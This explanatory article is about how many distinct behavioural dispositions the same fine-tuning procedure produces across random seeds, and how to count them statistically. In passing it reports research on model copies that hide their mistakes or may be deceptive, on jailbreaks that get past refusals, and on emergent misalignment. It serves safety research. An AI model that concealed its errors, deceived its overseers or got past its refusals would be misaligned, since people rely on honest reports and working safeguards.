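# How many distinct dispositions the same fine-tuning procedure can produce

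## The question and the terms it needs

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large body of general data. Developers use it to turn a raw language model into an assistant, or to teach a model a narrow skill. Each run involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples, which are set by a number called the seed. Two runs with different seeds produce models with different weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but the models may or may not behave differently.

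Suppose a developer fine-tunes one base model (the model that a fine-tuning run starts from) a hundred times, with the same dataset and settings but a different random seed each time. All the copies do the trained task about equally well. The developer then examines their dispositions, meaning stable tendencies in how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data, such as what it refuses or which goal it pursues when two goals that agreed during training conflict. The copies might all share one disposition, apart from small noise. They might fall into a few discrete kinds, perhaps seventy that admit their mistakes and thirty that hide them, with nothing in between. Or they might spread over a continuous range, so that almost any rate of admitting mistakes appears in some copy. Mixtures are possible, such as two kinds with a spread inside each.

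Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, ran a small version of this experiment. In twenty separate runs, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on an arithmetic puzzle that involves combining four numbers to reach a target. The starting model already tended to report its failures, and the reward scored only the solution. Across the runs, the share of puzzles solved ranged from 0.340 to 0.490, while the share of failures the model reported ranged from 0.257 to 0.903. Copies trained the same way can therefore be fairly uniform in one respect and vary widely in another, so the question of how many dispositions a procedure produces has to be answered separately for each disposition.

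### Pretraining, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model starts with random weights. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. The software computes a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse, and changes the weights in small steps to lower it. Everything after pretraining is called post-training, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from post-training.

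*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, which mostly teaches it a format and the habit of following instructions. Preference fine-tuning uses judgements about which of several answers is better, and it shapes style and other qualities that are hard to write down as rules. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Chance plays a different role in this last method than in supervised fine-tuning, because the model trains on its own outputs rather than on a fixed set of texts.

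Many fine-tuning runs leave the original weights alone and train a low-rank adapter, a technique that Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). Take a weight matrix W₀ with k rows and d columns. The method freezes W₀ and learns two thin matrices, B with k rows and r columns and A with r rows and d columns, where r is much smaller than k or d. For an input x, the layer then computes

y = W₀x + BAx.

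With k = d = 4,096 and r = 16, the run trains 131,072 numbers for this layer instead of 16.8 million. A usually starts with small random values and B starts at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains. The product BA is therefore zero at first, so every copy starts out behaving exactly like the base model, whatever its seed.

The seed affects training from the first step because it determines the random matrix A. One step of plain gradient descent with step size η leaves A unchanged, because the gradient for A contains the factor B, which starts at zero. The same step moves B to −ηGAᵀ, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix. The layer's effective weights therefore change by −ηGAᵀA, whereas training without an adapter would change them by −ηG.

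### What a seed changes and what it leaves to the hardware

In pretraining the seed typically decides every initial weight. A fine-tuning seed has less to decide:

- It sets the order of the training examples. In some experiments this is all it sets, as with the post-training seeds that Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used.
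- It sets the initial values of any parts that the base model lacked, such as a new output layer or the matrix A of an adapter. With an earlier generation of language models, Dodge and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) that these initial values and the data order contributed about equally to the variance in performance.
- In reinforcement learning it also decides which outputs the model happens to sample. A turn of phrase that appears in a few early successes gains probability, then appears more often in later samples, and so has more chances to earn reward again.

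The effect can be large compared with those that researchers usually study. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three adapter runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed. Scores varied more between these runs than under any change of data or recipe that the researchers tried, though all three models still wrote their reasoning entirely in Greek, as training intended. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward objectives for reinforcement learning, with three seeds each. Under one objective, the effect of interest was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for the three seeds. Three runs are far too few to describe the spread, but they are enough to show that a conclusion based on one run can be unreliable.

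Training runs that use the same random seed can still produce different models. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add up many partial sums in parallel, and the order can change with the hardware, the software or the way a batch of data is split. The resulting errors are tiny, but training can amplify them. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the initial parameters leads to a vastly different final model.

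Feng and colleagues tested this. They kept the seed and the data order fixed and changed only how the software split each batch into smaller pieces, which in exact arithmetic would leave the gradient identical. Across six such configurations, the rate of admitted failures ranged from 0.186 to 0.848. When they ran one configuration five times without changes, the results were identical to the last bit. Rounding error is therefore another arbitrary input to the run, and for counting dispositions it works like a second seed. An experimenter can keep it fixed on one machine but probably not when moving to another.

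Three kinds of variation need separate treatment because the number of dispositions depends on which one varies: the fine-tuning seed, the seed used to pretrain the base model, and deliberate changes to data or settings. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) found that the pretraining seed had a much larger effect than the fine-tuning seed in a small synthetic setting. Deliberate changes to data or settings alter the procedure itself, so they don't show how many dispositions the same procedure can produce.

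### What the training data leave open

Out-of-distribution behaviour is a model's behaviour on kinds of input that the training data did not cover. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that this behaviour is hard to predict because a training set determines a model's behaviour only on a narrow range of inputs, and infinitely many functions agree on that range but differ elsewhere. A problem is underspecified when several models that behave differently are equally good according to the data and the loss.

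The term "underspecification" comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained the same systems repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the seed, and confirmed that the copies scored alike on ordinary test data. They then gave the copies stress tests, which probe behaviour that matters in practical use. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health-record prediction, the copies scored differently from one another on these tests. If the new inputs had merely been harder, all the copies would have got worse together.

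A control experiment by Feng and colleagues isolates the cause of this variation by changing only how firmly training specified when to use a phrase. They first put "Thanks for the question." into some training examples, with nothing in the prompt to indicate when it belonged. After reinforcement learning, the frequency of the phrase ranged from 0 to 0.90 across runs. When they instead tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. The large spread in admitting failure is not universal, since smaller trials with models from the Gemma and Phi families did not show it.

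When training data are underspecified, many solutions fit them, but training need not produce them all. A training method's inductive biases, its tendencies to favour some solutions over others, may lead every run to the same one. Repeated runs could therefore produce one disposition, a few, or a continuous range. One case that has drawn much attention is emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes this as broadly harmful behaviour that results from fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code.

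### Path dependence

In the 2022 essay *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, what a network learns early differs between runs, persists to the end of training and shapes what it learns later. When it is low, runs reach much the same result, and late reorganisations of the network often remove what formed early. Hebbar and Hubinger take no firm position on which description fits real networks.

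Hebbar and Hubinger also warn that path dependence is a bundle of properties, which they suspect go together but which might not. One is variance across runs, meaning how much the final models differ in behaviour and internal structure when training is repeated with new seeds. Another is whether the models form distinct clusters. They may vary along a spectrum, or each may clearly belong to one of a small number of types. To illustrate types, Hebbar and Hubinger imagine a model that answers five related reasoning questions either all with "yes" or all with "no". High variance alone doesn't show whether models fall into types, so the range from 0.257 to 0.903 in the arithmetic experiment is compatible with either possibility.

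Clusters can also be stable, meaning that a run falls into one early in training and stays there. The effect of a small change to the weights then fades almost completely as training continues, while a large enough change moves the model to the other cluster, where it remains. But clusters can exist for a while without being stable. Hebbar and Hubinger sketch a case in which each run acquires either component C or component D, until a component E arises late in training and destroys both. The number of dispositions one would count therefore falls from two halfway through training to one at the end.

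They leave open whether greater consistency over time means less consistency between runs. A simple picture of path dependence suggests that it does, since if early accidents persist, the middle of a run helps predict its end but other runs do not. In a comment under the essay, one reader objected to talk of a high or low path-dependence "world", because some training processes are probably path dependent and others are not. The same reader noted that two models behaving differently is enough to show that a process is path dependent, while showing the opposite would require showing that two models are equivalent on basically all inputs.

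### What follows for safety

A company that tests the exact model it ships doesn't need other copies trained the same way to behave alike. Their similarity matters when the company retrains the model and relies on the old results, or when it adopts a safety method that someone else tried on a single run. Chang and colleagues studied 150 small models and conclude that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its refusals) found on one checkpoint is evidence about one pretraining run, and only partly about the data behind it. One careful evaluation can cover all the copies if they vary little, but if they fall into a few discrete kinds, it covers only the kind that was tested.

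Hebbar and Hubinger argue that high path dependence makes early checks more useful, because a property found in the middle of training will probably survive to the end. A developer could then examine a model's goals while the model is still simple enough to understand, and correct them while the correction is likely to last. Under low path dependence, the model can reorganise late in training and invalidate the check.

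High path dependence makes it harder for laboratories to copy each other's results, since they might have to reproduce a procedure very exactly to get the same alignment. Hebbar and Hubinger suggested that if alignment and capability depend closely on each other, a careless copy would also lose capability, and the laboratory would notice. The arithmetic experiment gives this idea little support. When the batch splitting changed, admitted failures ranged from 0.186 to 0.848, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 0.327 and 0.463. A laboratory that judged its copy by the task score could easily have missed the change in admitted failures.

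UK AISI lists mapping these endpoints as a research problem. It observes that runs with identical architectures can end in qualitatively different solutions, some harmless and others perhaps deceptive, and proposes a "phase diagram" of them, like the charts that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas. Researchers would have to find a few measurable quantities that distinguish the phases, learn which conditions (the scale of the initial weights, the learning rate, the order of the data) lead to each one, and work out whether anyone can monitor and steer a large run in time. The problem is broader than the hundred seeds because it includes deliberate changes to the procedure.

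In an October 2025 keynote, which colleagues wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, contrasted two possible worlds. In "Adversaria", alignment is a security problem because optimisation produces capable systems that find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant. Safeguards must therefore hold in the worst case, and partial solutions give false comfort. In "Basinland", alignment is a hard problem of navigation. Training has many basins of attraction, and a model that starts near a good one can move the rest of the way in with help from automated methods and other AIs. Some error is tolerable there, and partial solutions add up. Irving said that nobody knows which world we are in, and that how people train and deploy AI may decide it.

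A basin in this sense is a set of starting points from which training leads to the same kind of outcome. In research on loss landscapes, the word instead means a region of weight space where any two models can be joined by a straight line without a barrier, which is a rise in loss along the line. Two models that share a basin under one definition may not share one under the other.

By 2026 Irving had left to co-found Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit, with colleagues from the institute and the research group Timaeus. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving hoped developers could make training more path-dependent, so that a model close enough to a good basin stays there and avoids a second, "evil" one. This would require dispositions to come in discrete kinds that form stable clusters, because in a continuous range nothing would pull a straying model back. Irving also acknowledged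 that a training algorithm might have no good equilibrium. In that case, a hundred copies it produced might all be bad while agreeing closely with each other.

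## Telling dispositions apart and counting them from a limited number of runs

The number of dispositions a researcher counts among copies of a model depends on which inputs they use to compare the copies and how far apart two copies must be to count as different. In the three Greek-reasoning runs in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, every copy reasoned in Greek, so by that measure the procedure produced one disposition. But the copies omitted the requested answer line in 10%, 41% and 3% of cases. A researcher who ignored differences below 50 percentage points would still count one disposition, while a threshold of 20 points would give two and a threshold of 5 points would give three.

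### Behaviour profiles

A behaviour profile lists how often a model shows a behaviour on each of a fixed set of prompts. Researchers measure each rate by sampling several responses to the prompt and recording the share that show the behaviour. Chang and colleagues sampled 20 responses per prompt and used a classifier to label refusals, which gave each model a profile of 3,211 rates. Each model is then a point in a 3,211-dimensional space, where copies that behave alike lie close together.

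Different measures of the distance between two profiles can disagree. The average absolute difference is easy to interpret because a value of 0.1 means that the two copies' rates differ by ten percentage points on average. Chang and colleagues used the correlation between profiles, which depends on which prompts a model refuses, not on how often it refuses overall. If one copy refuses exactly half as often as another on every prompt, their correlation is 1, though a user would find them very different. The choice of measure mattered in Chang and colleagues' data because the pretraining corpus had little influence on which prompts got past a model's refusals but accounted for about half of the variance in how often prompts did.

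Researchers can also compare the probabilities that two models assign to each next token (a word or piece of a word) instead of comparing finished responses. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel did this for models with different pretraining seeds in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025). They used the average Kullback–Leibler divergence per token, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. The models agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent words and function words than on rare words and content words. The average divergence over ordinary text can therefore be small even when copies differ on the words that carry most of the meaning.

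Prompts that every copy handles the same way make all copies look alike. To remove this agreement, Chang and colleagues took 1,212 prompts, each combining one of 300 requests with one of 91 templates. They estimated how much each request and each template contributed to a model's rates, and subtracted both. The correlation between models built on the same base model was higher than the correlation between models with different pretraining seeds by 0.210 before the subtraction and by 0.525 after it.

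A long enough profile can distinguish almost any two pretraining runs. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned each of 75 base models twice, with different seeds. Given one fine-tuned model's profile, they could always pick out the other model with the same base from 75 candidates. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, they succeeded in 98% of attempts. By that standard the 150 models fall into 75 kinds, but statistics can't settle whether to call these 75 dispositions, because that depends on whether the differences would matter to a user or developer.

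A related measure, predictive multiplicity, describes how much equally good models disagree. Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022), in *Representational Multiplicity Should Be Exposed, Not Eliminated*, take a set H of models whose error rates differ by less than some tolerance and a set S of inputs, and define

PM(S, H) = average over inputs x in S of √Var(h(x)),

where the variance runs over the models h in H. They adapted the idea from earlier work by Marx and colleagues. Its advantage over comparing accuracies is that two training methods can both yield 99.0% accuracy while the copies from one of them disagree far more about individual inputs.

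Predictive multiplicity measures how much copies disagree, but not how many kinds of copy there are. Suppose half the copies answer "yes" to each of ten yes-or-no prompts. If each copy answers either "yes" to all ten or "no" to all ten, there are two kinds. If each copy's answers are independent across prompts, there can be up to 1,024. The standard deviation on each prompt is 0.5 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. To count kinds, researchers have to look at how answers to different prompts correlate across copies.

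Agreement on a small test set is also weak evidence of agreement elsewhere. Heljakka and colleagues picked the 1,000 images on which their classifiers disagreed least. Disagreement over the full test set was uncorrelated with the remaining disagreement on those images, but strongly correlated with differences in the networks' internal activations on them.

### Separating real differences from sampling noise

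If a model's true refusal rate on a prompt is 0.5, the rate observed over 20 responses has a standard deviation of 0.11, so the observed rates of two identical models will often differ by 15 percentage points or more on that prompt. Across a whole profile, this noise lowers the measured correlation between two models below its true value.

Spearman's correction, which dates from 1904, undoes the effect:

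corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(ρ₁ρ₂).

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two profiles. A profile's reliability is the expected correlation between two measurements of the same model, each made with fresh samples. Suppose that two profiles correlate at 0.72 and have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. The square root of 0.8 × 0.9 is about 0.85, and dividing 0.72 by 0.85 gives a corrected correlation of about 0.85. Noise therefore accounts for roughly half of the gap between 0.72 and a perfect correlation of 1.

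Researchers can estimate reliability without collecting more data. Chang and colleagues computed one profile from a model's odd-numbered responses and another from its even-numbered ones, then correlated the two. Each half has only ten responses per prompt, so the correlation r between them understates the reliability of the full profile. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), adjusts for that. If the halves correlate at 0.67, the full profile has a reliability of about 0.8. When reliability is low, the correction becomes erratic because it divides by a small and uncertain number, and the result can exceed 1.

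The correction removes only noise that is independent between the two profiles. If a classifier mislabels a certain style of answer and two copies share that style, the error makes them look more alike than they are. Chang and colleagues checked for this by hand-labelling 1,200 responses from four models. With the classifier's labels, the correlation was 0.203 higher between models that shared a base model than between those that didn't. With the human labels, the gap was 0.156, with a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294. The difference between base models was therefore real, but its size is uncertain with so few models.

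Cut-offs can make noise look like a difference in kind. The same study flagged prompts on which a model failed to refuse at least 90% of the time. Models with the same base but different fine-tuning seeds had profiles that correlated at 0.984 after correction, yet a prompt flagged for one model was flagged for the other only 75% of the time. Many rates were presumably close to 90%, where a slight difference or sampling noise can move them across the cut-off. Anyone who sorts copies by these yes-or-no flags will count too many kinds.

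### Lucky seeds and fresh data

A finite set of test inputs also adds noise, even when the model's answer to each input is fixed. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, measured this noise by training a small image classifier 60,000 times at each of four training lengths. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. After 64 passes through the training data, accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

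Jordan then split the test images into two halves. If some seeds produced better models, runs that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. But the top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the best run on the first half was not above average on the second.

The reason is that the copies made nearly independent errors. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one particular image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were unrelated, 21.97% of networks should have got both right, and 21.83% did. Jordan used this to estimate how much the copies differ in accuracy on the whole population of images from which the test set came. With n test images, the estimate of that variance is

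n/(n − 1) × [Var(test error) − (1/n²) × Σ Var(errorᵢ)],

where each variance runs over the training runs and errorᵢ is 1 if a run gets image i wrong and 0 otherwise. The subtracted term is the variance that independent errors would produce by themselves. They would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, against the observed 0.149, which leaves about 0.033 points of real variation. When Jordan trained for only four passes, most of the variation was real: 0.52 points out of 0.56.

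The fully trained copies still differ, and in a further experiment two networks with different seeds disagreed on about 5% of the test images. But each copy's errors were scattered, with no theme that would help predict the next one. A disposition affects many inputs at once, so it shows up as correlated behaviour across prompts. If copies differ in their tendency to flatter users, those that flatter more on one half of the prompts should also flatter more on the other half. Jordan also proved that the real variance in error rate equals the average covariance between pairs of inputs, and the same calculation works for any rate computed over a set of prompts.

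Correlated differences appeared when Jordan tested on unfamiliar kinds of images. Jordan trained 1,000 larger classifiers on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs, and estimated the real standard deviation in accuracy on five test sets. It was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.071 on a newer set meant to match them. On three sets that differed from the training data, it ranged from 0.179 to 0.257 and was highest for sketches. This matches the stress tests of D'Amour and colleagues, though the differences were still small.

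Copies that did well on one set of unfamiliar images did not consistently do well on others either. Accuracy on the sketches was essentially unrelated to accuracy on a set of objects in odd positions and settings (R² = 0.001, so one explained 0.1% of the variance in the other). It was only weakly related to accuracy on a third set, which also contained many sketch-like pictures (R² = 0.14). The copies would therefore fall into different groups depending on which test was used to sort them.

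Fine-tuning can also produce real differences on familiar inputs. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a language model from 2018, 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points for the smaller model, but the real differences had a standard deviation of only 0.21 points. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. The larger model was known to be unstable in fine-tuning, so these results don't show that size makes copies differ.

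Some properties vary widely across seeds even when accuracy barely does. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to prove for each test image that no tiny change to the pixels could alter the network's answer. Across seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, while the share of images with a successful proof had a standard deviation of 28.9 points at one size of pixel change. When they split the 100 test images into halves, networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.966. On photographs of the surface of Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.311. Whether a seed's advantage carries over to other inputs therefore has to be checked for each property and each kind of input.

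### One broad spread or several kinds

Hartigan's dip test is a common way to check whether real differences between copies form a continuous range or separate groups. It finds the best-fitting single-peaked distribution and measures the largest gap between that distribution and the observed one. A gap larger than chance would plausibly produce is evidence of more than one peak.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, applied the test to language models. They took a model with half a billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and continued training it on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice exam questions, using 80 seeds per mixture. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, the copies split into two groups. Those in one group scored near 0% because they had not relearned how to answer in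 the required format, and those in the other scored 25% or more, which is at least as good as guessing. Because two layers were randomised, the experiment falls somewhere between pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning.

The number of groups depended on what the researchers measured and on the training mixture. The distribution of loss on the training text had a single smooth peak across the same number of seeds, so someone measuring only loss would have seen one kind of model. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero, and when they made up more than 20%, all copies scored around the guessing rate or above it.

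Peaks can also be artefacts of scoring, because an all-or-nothing score can turn a gradual difference into two groups. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the loss for the exam answers, which varies smoothly, and still found more than one peak (p < 0.001). In some other settings, including one with a larger model, groups appeared in the loss but not in accuracy.

Rates have a similar problem because they cannot go below 0 or above 1. Suppose that the copies' log-odds of refusing a request, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a refusal rate p, follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2. Most researchers would call that a single continuous population, yet the refusal rates peak near 2% and 98%, with fewer copies in the middle. A user would see a real difference between copies from the two peaks. But the peaks are poor evidence that training pulls runs towards separate outcomes,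 so it is worth checking whether they also appear on the log-odds scale.

The opposite mistake, counting two kinds as one, is also possible. If two equally common kinds each have a bell-shaped spread of the same width, their combined distribution has two peaks only when their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Otherwise it has a single peak, and the dip test can't show that there are two kinds.

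When copies differ on many prompts, researchers can run a clustering algorithm on their whole profiles. Some of these algorithms, such as the popular k-means method, divide the data into as many clusters as the user requests, even if the data contain no separate groups. Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, ran simulations to see when clustering methods detect true groups. About 20 cases per group were enough if the centres of the groups lay about four standard deviations apart. At three standard deviations, methods that let a case belong partly to several groups did better than k-means. Once there were enough cases, adding more hardly helped. Small differences on many separate measurements add up and made groups easier to detect, which is a reason to use long profiles.

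Collecting enough examples of a rare kind takes many runs. If one copy in twenty belongs to a certain kind, it takes about 400 runs to collect 20 examples of it. Researchers can also group copies by whether a loss barrier separates their weights, but these groups may not match the ones based on behaviour.

### The effective number of outcomes

A plain count of dispositions gives one that appears once in a thousand runs the same weight as one that appears in half of them. The effective number of dispositions corrects for this. If pᵢ is the share of runs that end in disposition i, the entropy of the shares is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and the effective number is e^H. Three equally common dispositions give exactly 3. With shares of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.394 and the effective number is about 1.5. Shares of 0.70 and 0.30 give about 1.8, so by this measure these two fairly balanced dispositions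 are more diverse than the three lopsided ones.

The effective number of dispositions describes how unpredictable a procedure is, but it can hide what matters most for safety. An effective number of 1.5 makes a procedure sound as if it almost always gives the same result, even if the 5% outcome is a model that conceals its mistakes. Reports should therefore include the share of runs that produced each disposition. Estimates from few runs also tend to be too low, because they leave out dispositions that no run happened to produce.

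When dispositions vary continuously, their effective number depends on how finely the researcher divides the range. If refusal rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, sorting them into tenths gives 10 outcomes and sorting them into hundredths gives 100. When dispositions fall into separate kinds, the number stops rising once the divisions are narrower than the gaps between kinds, at least until they are narrow enough to pick up variation within each kind.

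### Outcomes that no run has shown

If an outcome has probability p, the chance that it never appears in N independent runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. For an outcome with a probability of 1%, that chance falls to 5% only after about 298 runs. The same formula gives an upper bound on the probability of an outcome that has not appeared. After 20 runs without it, the bound is 13.9%, because any higher probability would make its absence less than 5% likely. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/N.

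| Number of runs | 95% upper bound for an outcome that never appeared | Chance of seeing a 10% outcome at least once | Chance of seeing a 1% outcome at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 27% | 3% |
| 5 | 45% | 41% | 5% |
| 20 | 14% | 88% | 18% |
| 100 | 3% | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 300 | 1% | over 99.9% | 95% |

The bound applies only to a single outcome that the researcher specified in advance, such as a model that never admits failure. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, approximates the combined probability of all outcomes that have not yet appeared. It equals the number of outcomes seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If 20 runs produce three kinds of model 17, 2 and 1 times, the estimated chance that the next run will show a new kind is 1/20, or 5%. When many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably more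 to come. If the counts are 14, 4 and 2, the estimate is zero, but 20 runs are too few to take that literally.

A method from optimisation can help estimate how many kinds of disposition exist in total. A common way to find the lowest point of a complicated function is to start many local searches from random points. Each search runs downhill to a local minimum, and the number of minima is unknown. Boender and Rinnooy Kan, in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, asked how many minima remain unfound after N searches have found w different ones. They treated each search as a random draw in which every minimum has a fixed probability of being found, equal to the share of starting points that lead to it.

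The data alone do not yield a usable answer, because the number of minima that makes the results most probable is always infinite. Boender and Rinnooy Kan therefore added prior assumptions. Before any search, every whole number of minima is equally likely, and for a given number of minima, every way of dividing the probability among them is equally likely. Under these assumptions the expected number of minima, given the results, is

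w(N − 1)/(N − w − 2).

For N = 20 searches that have found w = 3 distinct minima, the expected total number of minima is 3 × 19/15 = 3.8. The most likely total is still 3, and the probability that all minima have already appeared is about 53%. The chance that the next search finds a new one is w(w + 1)/(N(N − 1)), or 3.2%. Unlike the Good–Turing estimate, these results depend only on N and w, so counts of 17, 2 and 1 give the same results as 14, 4 and 2.

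The assumptions fit fine-tuning reasonably well. If only the seed changes, each run is an independent draw from the same set of outcomes with fixed probabilities. Boender and Rinnooy Kan point out that the method works even if the starting points are not evenly distributed. The weakest assumption is the prior on the shares, which makes very rare kinds unlikely. With three kinds, it gives any particular one only a 2% chance of having a share below 1%. A procedure with one dominant disposition and several rare ones could easily have more kinds than the formula suggests. On standard test functions with two to ten minima, the researchers had to roughly double the number of searches to find each new minimum.

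The method also requires a clear rule for when two outcomes are the same. If copies spread over a continuous range and the rule is strict, nearly every run will count as a new kind, and the estimate becomes enormous or undefined. That result is evidence against a small set of discrete kinds, which would produce more and more repeats as runs are added.

### Why three to five seeds settle little

Studies of fine-tuned language models usually have far fewer runs than this. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses three seeds to study cognitive biases, and notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. It summarises each bias by a majority vote over the seeds, which is sensible for finding the bias's typical direction but discards the exceptions that someone counting dispositions would want to keep.

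A few seeds can support a claim about an average. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports five fine-tuning runs of GPT-2, a small early language model, in a study of how models learn which sentence patterns to avoid. In one condition the measured shift was between +0.66 and +0.84 in all five runs, and every effect went in the predicted direction with every seed. The typical effect is therefore unlikely to go the other way, but five runs in agreement are still compatible with exceptions in up to 45% of runs.

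Small samples often miss a second disposition even when it is common. If 70% of runs produce models that admit their mistakes and 30% produce models that hide them, three runs will all produce the same disposition 37% of the time, and five runs will do so 17% of the time. With a 90 to 10 split, five runs will all produce the same disposition 59% of the time.

When a few seeds disagree, it is hard to tell whether one failed in a distinct way or the scores simply vary. The three Greek-reasoning copies scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on average. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* interprets this as an occasional failure rather than an even scatter. That interpretation has some support, since three draws from a single bell curve split so unevenly only about 4% of the time. Much of the drop was on logic questions, where the score fell from above 50 to 35.6. But if some runs do fail in a distinct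 way, one failure in three runs gives a 95% confidence interval for their share of about 1% to 91%. If the scores simply vary, their standard deviation of 4.4 points has a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. By the same study's calculations, reliably detecting a difference of 6.3 points between two recipes would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40 per recipe.

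Boender and Rinnooy Kan's formula is equally unhelpful with so few runs. With three runs, the expected number of kinds is infinite whatever the results. With five runs, the expected number is 2 if all the copies are alike, 8 if there are two kinds among them, and infinite if there are three or more.

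## Small models and agents that differ only in their random seed

Small models take so little compute to train that several groups have repeated one training procedure a hundred times or more, which is enough to show how the results are distributed. Some of these groups fine-tuned copies of a single base model, as in the thought experiment with a hundred seeds. Others trained from scratch, so the seed set every initial weight. Their results show what training can do in principle, but not how much models differ when they start from the same weights.

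### Equal scores, different handling of sentence structure

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times from the same pretrained weights to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Only the initial weights of a new output layer and the order of the training examples changed between runs. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

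The copies differed widely on HANS, which tests whether a model uses sentence structure or only word overlap to judge if one sentence implies another. In the training data, a sentence usually implies another that reuses its words, so a model can do well by answering "implies" whenever the words overlap. HANS includes pairs where that answer is wrong, such as "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse". On pairs with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. Across all the word-overlap pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. Guessing would have scored 50%, so most copies relied heavily on the shortcut.

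The fine-tuning gave every copy some of the same habits, while other habits varied with the seed. When the shortcut gave the right answer, all the copies scored at least 93% in each broad category. When the second sentence reversed the roles in a passive ("The pilot was thanked by the nurse" followed by "The pilot thanked the nurse"), no copy got more than 4% right.

The reported figures fit a broad spread better than two separate groups. If every copy had scored near 5% or near 55%, a mean of 28% would imply a standard deviation of about 25 points, twice what McCoy and colleagues observed, so many copies must lie in between. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the loss landscape has many equally attractive local minima, and that small accidents determine which one a run reaches. They measured only behaviour, but *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*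 (2023) reports that later work compared the weights and found the better and worse copies in separate basins.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same instability in a larger BERT. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each base model 20 times per task. On one task, all 100 copies did well at rating how similar two sentences are, with correlations to human ratings of 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then measured how much closer each copy rated "a nurse is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. They compared these gaps with the real share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across copies, so copies with nearly the same task score relied on gender to very different degrees.

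Part of that range comes from the five pretraining seeds. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, the same researchers found the main direction in which similarity ratings differed among 20 fine-tuned copies of one base model. This direction accounted for 22% of the variation, and its extremes matched gender stereotypes. Copies at one end treated "man" and "nurse" almost as a contradiction, while copies at the other end did not. This suggests that the copies differed in disposition and not only in scattered errors.

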